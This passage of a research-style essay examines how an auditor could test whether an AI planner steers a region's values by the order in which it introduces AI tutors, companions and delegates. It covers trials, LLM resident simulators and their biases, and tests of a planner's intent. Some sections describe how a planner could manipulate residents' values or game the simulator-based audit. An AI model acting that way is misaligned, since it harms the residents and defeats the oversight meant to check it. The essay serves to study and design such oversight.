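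Medical researchers randomise the order of treatments in crossover trials. Half the patients take drug A and then drug B, and the other half take B and then A. The main hazard is carry-over, where the first drug still affects patients after they have started the second. Researchers usually leave a gap between the drugs to let the first one wear off. An order auditor would instead keep the first change in place when the second arrived, because the auditor wants to measure carry-over. The auditor would then compare the two groups once both had lived with both changes.

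A sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial randomises participants again at each stage, often with options that depend on how the last stage went. Communities could draw lots for their first change. Those that voted to keep it would then draw lots for a second, and those that rejected it would draw lots between waiting a year and trying something else. This design suits plans that residents can halt. It also lets the auditor test a rule, such as introducing delegates only where most people want to keep their companions.

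The number of people needed is manageable. Suppose endorsement has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two orders, at the usual 5% significance level. Each order then needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.05² ≈ 251 people.

This assumes that people go through the changes separately, but a whole community would adopt them together, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. Suppose 5% of the variation in endorsement lies between communities (an intracluster correlation of 0.05) and the auditor surveys 50 residents in each. Each order then needs a sample 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large, which is about 866 people, or 18 communities. Surveying more people in each community helps only a little, since the auditor would still need 13 communities per order even with unlimited residents in each.

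Comparing every pair of the six orders takes 15 comparisons, and a standard correction for that many raises the requirement to about 32 communities per order, or 192 in total. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good orders differ by less than 0.05, the auditor would need about 19 communities for each.

A government could hardly randomize the order in which communities adopt AI tutors, companions and delegates, even though it could find 192 communities. The trial would take as long as the plan itself. Delegates who vote on regional matters can't serve only half the region. Communities that agree to a random order may be unusually comfortable with AI, and nobody could restore residents' earlier values afterwards.

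Randomised trials therefore suit only small or reversible changes, such as six months with a companion or a delegate that votes on one neighbourhood budget. They could show whether order matters over months, but residents who know that the delegate will be gone by summer may judge it more leniently than a permanent one.

### Places that changed in different orders

For larger changes, the auditor could look for places that made them in different orders, rather than run an experiment. But people choose the second change partly based on how the first one went.

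Suppose 100 towns adopt companions first. A few years later, people have warmed to AI in 60 of them and grown wary of it in the other 40, and the warm towns are much more likely to go on to delegates:

| Mood after companions | Towns | Towns that then adopt delegates | Average endorsement once they have both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 60 | 54 | 0.8 |
| Wary | 40 | 12 | 0.4 |

Across the 66 towns that adopted both, endorsement averages 0.73. That is too high as an estimate of what would happen if every town followed this order, because most of the wary towns dropped out. The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986, restores the original proportions:

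average of Y(CG) = Σₗ E[Y | C first, L = l, G second] × P(L = l | C first)

L is whatever researchers recorded between the two changes, here the town's mood. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The auditor repeats the calculation for towns that started with delegates and subtracts one result from the other. A fuller version also averages over differences between the towns before the first change. A longer plan adds another L after each change.

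If companions tend to make people warmer toward AI and delegates tend to make them wary, the resulting difference in mood between towns is part of the effect of the order. Comparing only towns in the same mood would remove that part of the effect.

The g-formula assumes no unmeasured confounding at each step. Among towns with the same recorded history, the choice of the next change must be unrelated to how residents would later judge the endpoint. A popular mayor who pushes delegates through and also makes people proud of them would break this assumption. So would an AI planner that chose each town's order using private forecasts of how residents would react, since researchers couldn't adjust for those forecasts. Some towns of each kind must also have taken each route. If no wary town had ever adopted delegates, the 0.4 in the table would be a guess.

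Real data on values are limited. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey, notes that most of its countries had only three surveys, and so only two steps of change. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trains language models to predict one wave of that survey from the previous wave and the events in between. Exact interview dates weren't available, so nobody could tell whether people had answered before or after an event in a survey year. The paper leaves those events out, which is a serious gap for an order audit.

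No society has lived with AI companions for twenty years, let alone with AI delegates, so the auditor will have to rely on simulation for most of the 42 missing judgements.

### Learning how preferences move

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for predicting, before anyone deploys a recommender system, how it would change its users. The method starts from records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network learns to infer each user's current preferences from that history, assuming that people are more likely to pick items they would find more engaging. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it show something to a simulated user. They then predict the user's choice, add it to the history, and repeat the process.

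They then compared the resulting preferences with "natural" ones, which they defined as the preferences people would develop if the recommender showed them items at random. The closest equivalent for an order audit would be an order drawn at random from the permissible ones.

Their measure is also a kind of cross-judgement, because it scores the items people chose under one recommender by the preferences they would have had otherwise. These were the true totals in their experiment:

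| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-run engagement ranked best when judged by the preferences it had produced, so an auditor who relied on own-order judgement would have picked it, even though it ranked worst by the other two sets of preferences.

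In practice nobody knows people's true preferences, so the researchers also scored the recommenders with their learned model. The model correctly ranked the penalised long-run recommender above the unpenalised one. But it gave the unpenalised one 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural preferences, when both true totals were negative. An order audit with the same kind of error would endorse a planner it should reject.

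All the users in this experiment were simulated, and they followed a rule taken from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. The researchers acknowledge that real users would probably be harder to predict. The model learned from 7,500 ten-step histories produced by a mixture of recommenders. A region has no such archive, because its residents will go through the plan only once.

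### Simulated residents

The auditor can use a language model in place of the missing archive, because these models have learned from a large amount of writing by people in many different circumstances. The auditor gives the model a resident's profile and a description of what has happened to them, then has it answer survey questions as that person.

This works well for short experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, including those published after its training data ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But they systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University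 of Technology. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, found that simulated participants in three foreign-policy experiments, some of them with groups, moved in the right direction, but the size of the effect could be wrong.

Auditors may not be able to identify a good simulator by checking whether its answers look like those of real people. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points out of 100 against about 23. But when estimating the effects of the interventions, the models had errors of about 9 points, against 4 for the regressions. Across countries,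 the correlation between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the estimated effects were was only 0.10.

Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases. In the most extreme case, the error in Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people would do rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to human responses, which an order auditor won't have. But an order effect is also a difference between two conditions, so realistic answers from simulated residents are poor evidence that a simulator has estimated it correctly.

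Predicting how attitudes change over time is closer to what the audit requires, and the best recent test of this is probably *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 1,034 US adults three times between September and November 2026, after their language model's training data ended. Their simulator used each person's first answers and the public news that followed to predict how that person's confidence in the economy would change over eight weeks, which included the midterm elections and a fall in share prices.

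The simulator did very well at predicting changes in the gaps between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with and without shares. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.77 without the three partisan comparisons. For individuals, the correlation was only 0.089 after accounting for where each person started. The simulator may therefore be more useful for estimating how the gap between the over-65s and everyone else would change than for predicting which residents would change their minds.

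The simulator also had access to the real news. An auditor can't know what the news will be in year 12 of GTC, so to simulate the region they would have to invent the scandals and elections as well as people's reactions to them.

Other tests over longer periods are less encouraging. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) simulated members of a Dutch survey panel using answers they had given before 2023. The best of these simulations matched the members' later answers in the panel's regular surveys 53.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model given no information about the person. The simulations were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers, and anyone who had spent ten years represented by an AI delegate would be rarer still.

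Larger models may not fix this quickly. Ziems, Held and colleagues had models predict people's 2019 survey answers from answers going back as far as 1986 (*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, 2026). They project that accuracy on this task will improve more slowly with scale than on most simulations of opinions and behaviour. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so today's strongest models could do better than the trend suggests.

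### Simulators that ignore order, and simulators that add it

If a simulator's answers didn't depend on the order of events, every plan would appear order-invariant, and this could happen in practice. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated people whom researchers had surveyed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date, the state of the pandemic and recent events barely changed their accuracy, which stayed between 78.4% and 78.8% for one model.

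All three of their DeepSeek models also failed to reproduce the human framing effect, which Gold and List attribute to the order in which people take up considerations. If Gold and List are right, a simulated population that isn't affected by framing might not show some of the order effects that real residents would.

The models in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* usually predicted the right direction of change in countries' values, with median agreement between 0.71 and 0.89, but they also predicted change in countries where values had hardly changed. This suggests checking whether a model has learned a country's particular history or only a general trend, which researchers can do by shuffling the steps of that history and seeing whether the fit gets worse. An auditor could do the same with a real town's records. If the simulator predicts the town's present values equally well from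 a scrambled history, the auditor can't rely on its finding that order doesn't matter in the region.

Language models can also produce order effects of their own. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate a US survey about affordable housing. Home-owners' support for a proposed development fell more than renters' when the site was an eighth of a mile away instead of 2 miles. The difference between the two drops was 0.285 on a four-point scale for real people and 0.242 for the best of eight models, but reversing the order of the questions shifted that model's estimate by 0.367, more than the effect itself.

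The same model's answers also varied far too little. Their variance was typically about a tenth of that of human answers. In the earlier example of trust in AI, a simulator with this fault would shrink the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.063. Even with the correct average, it would produce an estimate that 79% of residents endorsed the endpoint, when the true figure was 60%.

Even the order of the answer options can change a model's answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a 0–1 scale, four times the difference the randomised trial above was designed to detect. Researchers can reduce this problem by reversing the options for half of the simulated respondents.

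Some of the cause lies inside the models. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) made 22 models answer yes or no to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and found that this changed how every model answered a different question about the same thing. Armstrong traced most of the effect to a single direction in each model's internal activity, and at most 17% of it remained after that direction was removed. A simulated resident who has just approved of companions could therefore become more or less likely to approve of delegates for reasons unrelated to how people would react.

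*CAPE* (2025) found that two older GPT models gave stable answers to a personality test when its questions were reordered, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B did not. But stability can be misleading. In Kang's test of one small model, the answers were nearly certain for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, so changing the order usually either left the answer unchanged or reversed it, whereas real populations shift by a few points.

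The auditor can estimate how large a false order effect the simulator adds by including changes whose order shouldn't matter, such as repainting the buses and renaming a park. If the simulated residents endorse the endpoint more when the buses are repainted first, the auditor should expect at least as large a false effect when comparing companions and delegates.

The wording of each history needs similar care. Zhang and Ma point out that telling a model someone is 65 may also lead it to assume they are retired or in poor health. Similarly, "delegates came first" may suggest a region with an authoritarian government, and the simulated residents would then react to that. The auditor can state such background facts and keep them the same in every order, but will never think of all of them.

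### How errors build up over twenty years

A twenty-year simulation of the region feeds each year's estimated values into the next. If the simulator overstates residents' shift towards trusting AI by 0.01 a year, the error will be 0.2 by year 20. If the yearly errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, they partly cancel out, and the typical error by year 20 is about 0.045. An overstatement that is the same in every order also drops out when the auditor subtracts one order's results from another's. Errors that affect some orders more than others are the dangerous ones. For example, a simulator that exaggerates how quickly people get used to companions will distort CTG more than GTC, because CTG gives people longer to get used to them.

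Votes make this worse. If real support for delegates would be 49% and the simulator estimates 51%, the simulated region will adopt them when the real one would not. Everything the simulator estimates after that describes a history that could not have happened with residents' consent. The auditor should simulate each order many times and report how often every vote passes.

Lin and colleagues' simulator provides some evidence of how fast forecasts deteriorate. Its typical error in forecasting the US consumer confidence index was 3.69 points one month ahead, 5.66 at three months and 6.78 at six. The error grew more slowly than simple accumulation would suggest, and the forecasts stayed more accurate than a forecast of no change. But consumer confidence tends to recover after a shock, whereas residents who have grown up with AI companions may have no earlier outlook to return to.

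Simulated people's values can also drift for reasons specific to the simulation. In Wu, Sheng and colleagues' *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), nine language models worked through dilemmas that grew more serious over five steps, with their own earlier choices included each time. The strength of their preferences changed between steps. One model's preference for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182 on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. The steps always came in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of higher stakes.

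People's answers can change when a question is repeated, even if nothing has happened in between. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when real people retook the same survey ten days later, 8.1% of their answers switched sides. With one language model, standard simulation methods gave rates of 14.9% to 18.1%, and a method designed to make simulated people more consistent gave 7.4%. This noise mostly cancels out in an average, but it would mislead an auditor who counted how many residents had changed their minds.

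Letting simulated residents talk to one another adds further errors. *DEBATE* (2025) compared discussion groups of real people with groups of simulated ones. Private disagreement fell by 0.11 among the real participants and by 0.33 among the simulated ones. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), opinions tended to jump where a standard mathematical model of opinion change predicted a gradual shift. Over twenty simulated years, a minority of older residents who dislike the endpoint could vanish from the results because their simulated counterparts give in too easily.

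### Who should build the simulator

The planner probably has the best simulator available, since it needed one to predict how residents would react to its plan. An auditor should not use that simulator to check the plan, even if the planner is honest. Suppose all six orders would really win 60% endorsement, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The order that looks best will appear to win about 66% on average, and the planner will propose it. An auditor who reruns the same simulator will get the same 66% and wrongly conclude that the order matters.

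A planner trying to pass the audit could use the same errors the other way, by searching for a plan whose orders all look equally good in the simulator although real residents would reject some of them. It would only need to know how the simulator behaves, even if someone else built it. The auditor should therefore choose the simulator before seeing the plan and keep the planner from running tests on the simulator.

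A planner that wrote the residents' profiles or the descriptions of the changes could use small details to push the results in either direction without changing the model. In one of Armstrong's models, changing only the instructions at the start of the conversation reversed how the model's internal circuit used its first answer. Li and Ji's results show how much a seemingly sensible choice of prompt can alter an estimated effect.

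Running several simulators helps only if their errors differ. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites evidence that language models told to argue for a particular view drift back towards their own biases, so a hundred simulated residents built on one model may share a single slant. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) questions researchers' common assumption that the prompt controls how a simulated person behaves, whichever model is used, and says that no earlier study had properly tested this by swapping models under matched conditions. The auditor should use models from different developers and avoid any that share a base model with the planner. Even these will have been trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

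Small randomised trials can check the simulators' predictions without depending on any model. Before the results of a six-month pilot are known, each simulator's operators can publish a prediction of which order residents will prefer and by how much. The auditor can then discard the simulators that did badly and use the errors of the rest as the minimum uncertainty in the twenty-year estimates.

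## A worked audit with numbers

All the numbers in this audit of the region's plan are invented, and they replace the invented scores and verdicts in earlier sections. The audit tracks one value, v, which measures from 0 to 1 how much weight residents give to deciding things for themselves. The average resident starts at 0.70.

- Tutors (T) lower v by 0.10.
- Companions (C) multiply v by 0.8.
- Delegates (G) replace v with 0.5v + 0.15, which moves it halfway to 0.30 from wherever it was.

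Residents always consent to tutors and companions. They consent to delegates only if v is at most 0.58 when the delegates arrive, and they endorse the endpoint only if their final v is at most 0.35. The planner recommends CGT here, whereas it recommended CTG in earlier examples.

Under CGT, companions take v from 0.70 to 0.56, just low enough for residents to accept delegates. Delegates take it to 0.43 and tutors to 0.33, so residents endorse the result. The same arithmetic for all six orders gives:

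| Order | v after each change | v when delegates arrive | Step consent throughout? | Endpoint endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCG | 0.60, 0.48, 0.39 | 0.48 | yes | no |
| TGC | 0.60, 0.45, 0.36 | 0.60 | no | no |
| CTG | 0.56, 0.46, 0.38 | 0.46 | yes | no |
| CGT | 0.56, 0.43, 0.33 | 0.56 | yes | yes |
| GTC | 0.50, 0.40, 0.32 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| GCT | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.70 | no | yes |

The plan fails the audit because residents endorse the endpoint after three of the six orders and reject it after the other three. Residents consent to every step in three orders, but CGT is the only one of these that also ends in endorsement. Judging by their starting values, residents would reject the endpoint, since 0.70 is twice the limit.

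The orders without step consent show what would happen if the region adopted delegates against residents' wishes. Under GCT, residents would refuse delegates at the first vote, yet they would end up with the lowest v of any order. An auditor who looked only at final endorsement might rank GCT best.

Every order leads to the same endpoint, so the verdict in cross-judgement depends only on the judge's v. Because their values differ, people shaped by CTG reject the endpoint whichever order produced it, while people shaped by CGT accept it.

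A difference of 0.05 between CTG and CGT could reverse a large majority. Suppose residents' starting values follow a bell curve around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and everyone responds to the changes in the same way. In every order, the three changes together shrink differences between residents to 0.4 of their original size, so the final standard deviation is 0.04. Then 69% of residents end up at or below 0.35 after CGT, compared with 23% after CTG.

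### Which pair of changes matters most

The auditor can find out which changes cause the disagreement by swapping neighbours. These are the results when the swapped pair comes last:

| Pair | Orders compared | Final v | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors and delegates | CTG and CGT | 0.38 and 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Companions and delegates | TCG and TGC | 0.39 and 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Tutors and companions | GTC and GCT | 0.32 and 0.30 | 0.02 |

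The order of tutors and delegates matters most. Delegates halve the effect of anything that came before them, so tutors end up lowering v by 0.05 if they arrive before delegates and by 0.10 if they arrive after. Residents endorse the endpoint only in the three orders that put delegates before tutors, and swapping any other two adjacent changes doesn't affect the verdict.

Kubo, Makino and Sakamoto (2024), in *Composition Orderings for Linear Functions and Matrix Multiplication Orderings*, study changes of this kind, each of which turns a number x into ax + b. If one change has the numbers a₁ and b₁ and another has a₂ and b₂, making the first change and then the second gives a result that is higher than the reverse order by

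b₂(1 − a₁) − b₁(1 − a₂).

For tutors and then delegates, this is 0.15 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The starting value doesn't appear in the formula, so the auditor would find the same difference in a region that began at 0.50 or 0.90. But the starting value does affect whether the difference changes the verdict. Residents who begin at 0.60 or below endorse the endpoint after every order, and those who begin above 0.825 reject it after every order.

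Later changes can hide part of the effect of reordering earlier ones. Swapping tutors and companions changes the result by 0.02 when they come last, but only by 0.01 when delegates follow (0.39 for TCG and 0.38 for CTG). An auditor who tested that swap only at the start of the plan would underestimate how much the two changes interact.

The work of Kubo and colleagues also implies that a planner may not need to search through many orders. For changes like these three, sorting them by the level each one pulls v towards, highest first, gives the lowest final v. Delegates pull v towards 0.30, companions pull it towards 0, and tutors push it down without limit, so the order is GCT. With twenty such changes, a planner could sort them instead of comparing about 2.4 quintillion orders.

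Step consent makes the planner's task harder, because residents would stop GCT at the first vote. Of the three orders they would accept, CGT has the lowest final v. The task also gets harder if several values affect one another. Kubo and colleagues proved that a general version of the problem with more than one number is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. This is only limited reassurance, because a planner needs only a good enough order to get approval.

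### How estimation error can erase the finding

A real auditor would have only estimates of the final values. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The difference between two independent estimates then has a standard error of √2 × 0.03, or about 0.042. If the auditor estimates 0.38 for CTG and 0.33 for CGT, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. This interval includes zero, so the auditor can't distinguish the two orders. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.01, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.08 and exclude zero, so the auditor could distinguish them.

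The verdicts are also uncertain, because several of the true values are close to the limit of 0.35. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chances are:

| | Standard error 0.03 | Standard error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| CGT wrongly appears to end in rejection | 25% | 2% |
| CTG wrongly appears to end in endorsement | 16% | 0.1% |
| All six verdicts are correct | 29% | 82% |

Even at 0.01, the auditor has a 16% chance of getting TGC wrong, because its true value of 0.36 is just over the limit.

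If v varied between residents with a standard deviation of 0.2, surveying about 45 people per order would give a standard error of 0.03, and surveying 400 would give 0.01. Simulating more residents reduces this sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself. In the twenty-year simulation described earlier, random yearly errors of 0.01 added up to about 0.045, which would be too large here.

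An error that is the same in every order can change the verdicts. A simulator that made every final value 0.03 too high would get all the swap differences right but would report that residents reject the endpoint after CGT, at 0.36. The auditor should therefore publish the estimated values and their margins as well as the verdicts. If the margins are too wide to separate the orders, the result is inconclusive, and the planner shouldn't be able to present it as a pass.

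### From one suspicious order to a pattern

Even if the estimates are good enough and the finding holds, it doesn't show that the planner chose CGT for its effect on residents' values. A planner that picked one of the six orders at random would choose CGT one time in six, so a single favourable choice is weak evidence. If three independent plans each had six orders, only one of which passed both tests, and the planner chose that order every time, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/216.

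That figure overstates the evidence of steering because it assumes that an honest planner picks at random from all six orders. An honest planner might well drop the orders that residents would refuse partway through. In this example that leaves three orders, so the chance of a favourable choice is 1/3 for one plan and 1/27 for three plans. The planner might also have practical reasons that happen to favour the same order.

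The assumption makes a large difference to the conclusion. Say the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the planner is steering people, and a steering planner would always choose the favourable order. The suspicion then rises as follows:

| How often an honest planner would choose the favourable order | Suspicion after one plan | Suspicion after three plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 40% | 96% |
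| 1 in 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 in 2 | 18% | 47% |

The odds were much clearer in a real case, the draws that county clerks in New Jersey hold for positions on the ballot. According to *Ballot Draw Day* (Wildstein, 2026), Nicholas Caputo, the clerk of Essex County from 1961 to 1991, drew the top line for the county's Democratic organisation in every election but one, at odds of 1 in 50 billion. Raw Story's *Republican sues over ‘statistical impossibility’ of NJ Democrats’ winning streak* describes a lawsuit that followed the draw of August 1984, the Democrats' 40th win in 41 draws. A fair coin would do at least that well in about one of every 52 billion sets of 41 tosses. The state's Supreme Court declared the dispute moot in July 1985 because the election was over.

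A fair ballot draw gives each of two parties an even chance, but nobody knows how often an honest planner would put delegates before tutors, so an auditor can't get odds like these just by collecting more plans. The plans also may not be independent. If companions are always the cheapest thing to introduce, three plans that start with companions are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

The auditor also has to count every plan the planner has made. Across twenty plans, each with six possible orders, a planner choosing at random has about a 67% chance of picking the favourable order at least three times, so finding three such plans would not be evidence of steering.

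### Would the planner choose the same order anyway?

The auditor can next check whether the planner's stated reasons explain why it put delegates before tutors, since that is how its order differs from CTG and wins endorsement. If the planner says that companions come first because they are ready now, that may be true, but CTG also puts companions first, so it doesn't explain the choice between the two orders. A relevant reason might be, for example, that teachers' contracts run until year 12 while the law on delegates will be ready in year 5, and the auditor can check both dates.

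Good practical reasons for a choice may still not be the reasons it was made. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

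To apply this to the region, suppose the planner scores the three orders that have step consent on practical grounds, such as cost and readiness, and adds 10 points if it expects residents to endorse the endpoint:

| Order | Practical score | Points for endorsement | Total | Total if endorsement were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCG | 60 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| CTG | 64 | 0 | 64 | 74 |
| CGT | 58 | 10 | 68 | 68 |

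The planner chooses CGT but would switch to CTG if endorsement were certain, so it chooses CGT to win endorsement. Both orders have the same endpoint, so CGT can win endorsement only by lowering v further. Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps towards an intended result as intended too, so by their reasoning the planner also intends to lower v.

If CGT had a practical score of 66 instead of 58, the planner would choose it in either case, by 76 to 64 or by 76 to 74, so the basic test would clear the planner. Ward and colleagues refine the test for agents with several reasons, such as someone who gives to charity partly to help, partly to look good and partly for the tax deduction. The refined test would still count endorsement among the planner's reasons, because CTG matches CGT's 76 only if it gets both the practical benefits and the endorsement. The auditor should therefore report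 separately whether endorsement influenced the choice and whether it was decisive.

An auditor who can't see the scores can change the planner's instructions and watch what it does. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an older language model, to make a user say "banana". It stopped giving hints once the user had said the word, but continued when the user said "apple". The auditor could tell the planner that residents have already agreed to endorse the endpoint whatever the order, and ask for a new plan. A less conspicuous test would be to lower the residents' starting value from 0.70 to 0.60. They would then endorse the endpoint after every order, so a planner that chose CGT only to win endorsement would have no reason to keep it.

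The planner's answers may vary, so one changed scenario is not enough. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method that scores the evidence for intention in a set of counterfactual scenarios and averages the scores. If the average falls between two thresholds, the method generates more scenarios, up to a fixed limit. An order-invariance audit could do the same by varying costs, dates and starting values.

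Changing the instructions can also change something the auditor didn't mean to change. In another test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. It seems more likely that naming the explosive helped the model recognize what it was translating, or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, telling a planner that endorsement is certain might reveal that it is being audited.

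The test also depends on what the planner believed. If its own forecast for CTG was 0.34, it expected residents to endorse the endpoint after either order, so it can't have chosen CGT over CTG to get their endorsement. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses a similar definition of intent but assumes that all the agents understand the situation's structure in the same way. An auditor can't assume this, and should ask for the planner's forecasts before showing it any others.

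### Removing the effect on values

The auditor can also ask what the planner would choose if its order had no effect on residents' values. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* as a way to train AI systems. They separate out the "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's preferences, which a system shouldn't use as a means to an end. They score each action as if those parts would develop as they would have under some default action.

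The paper's simplest example is an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent whose score treats the person as staying on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this second agent takes the short way.

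For the region, the auditor has to choose a default course for v, and the choice can change the result. Suppose v follows the course it would take under CTG (0.70, 0.56, 0.46, 0.38) whatever the planner does. All three orders in the scoring table still get their votes, and residents reject the endpoint after each one, so the planner chooses by practical score. A planner that gives CGT a score of 58 now switches to CTG, and one that gives it 66 keeps CGT.

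If the default is TCG instead, v is 0.60 after the first change. Delegates then fail their vote if they come second, as they do under CGT, so even the planner with good practical reasons has to give up CGT. If v stays at 0.70, delegates fail their vote in every order. The auditor should therefore choose the default before seeing what the planner does with it, and report results for more than one default.

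These calculations need a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't measure an effect that acts through some causal paths and not others. The region's votes depend on its values, and its later values depend on those votes, so no pilot could remove one of these effects and keep the other.

### A plan that passes although values move a long way

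Now suppose each change subtracts a fixed amount from v. Tutors and companions each lower it by 0.10, and delegates lower it by 0.20. Every order takes v from 0.70 to 0.30, and residents endorse the endpoint after all six orders, so the plan passes.

Kubo and colleagues proved exactly when all orders agree for changes of the form ax + b. Leaving aside changes that do nothing, either every change must add or subtract a fixed amount, or every change must move v towards or away from the same level. An order audit would therefore also pass three changes that each moved v halfway to zero, because it tests how the effects combine, not how large they are.

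The votes along the way can still depend on the order. Delegates need v to be at most 0.58, which happens only if tutors and companions have both come first. The planner could propose TCG or CTG, win every vote and pass the audit, even though residents would have rejected the endpoint at the start.

Kanwal and Tran's proposed cap on influence might catch this plan. It limits both the gap from the baseline at each step and the sum of the gaps. If v would have stayed at 0.70 without the plan, the gaps under TCG are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. A limit of 0.30 on any one gap would block the plan in any order, because every order ends with a gap of 0.40.

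The limit on the sum is easier to get around. The gaps add up to 0.70 under TCG and 0.90 under GTC, so a planner could stay within a limit of 0.75 by leaving delegates until last. The outcome also depends on the baseline. If v would have fallen steadily to 0.45 without the plan, the final gap would be only 0.15.

Removing the planner's incentive to change values wouldn't necessarily prevent the fall either. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommender chose topics at random. Carroll and colleagues cite this result as a reason to count side effects as influence, whether or not the system was trying to cause them. In the region, a planner that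 minimized only cost would still take v from 0.70 to 0.30.

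## When orders disagree without steering

Someone who reads a novel and then sees the film may judge both differently from someone who saw the film first, even though nobody manipulated either of them. The order of large changes to how people live could affect their judgments in the same way. A plan can therefore fail an order audit simply because people's values depend on their history.

This would be the usual result in the worked audit. Most mixtures of changes don't meet Kubo and colleagues' conditions for every order to give the same final value, so the final values differ between orders. If those values lie close to the limit for endorsement, the verdicts will differ too.

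If honest plans often fail the audit, a failure is weak evidence of steering. Suppose 80% of honest plans fail and 95% of steering plans do. An auditor who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a plan steers should raise that to only about 12% after the plan fails.

The auditor therefore needs to find out why the orders disagree. Residents may have learned different things along the way or experienced the same change differently. They may have lacked preparation that another order would have provided, or their values may have settled at one of several stable points. Any of these could be true, but a planner that had steered people could also use any of them as an excuse.

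### Is it unreasonable for order to matter?

Philosophers have argued about this on a much smaller scale. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) and other studies showed that the order of stories affects moral judgements, and some philosophers concluded that such judgements are unreliable. Horne and Livengood argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) that this conclusion doesn't follow on either of two readings of the argument.

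Orders may disagree because of updating effects, where people judge a story differently because they have already read another one. There is good evidence for these effects, but they needn't be irrational. For example, a juror who has already heard the alibi will, and should, listen differently to the eyewitness.

The other reading concerns genuine ordering effects, which researchers measure only after everyone has seen all the material. A difference is then harder to justify. But the evidence for these effects is weaker, and anyone who rejected every kind of judgement that shows them would have to reject much of reasoning, testimony, memory and perception. Even the same material can be different evidence in a different order. For example, a smile followed by a frown is evidence of something different from a frown followed by a smile.

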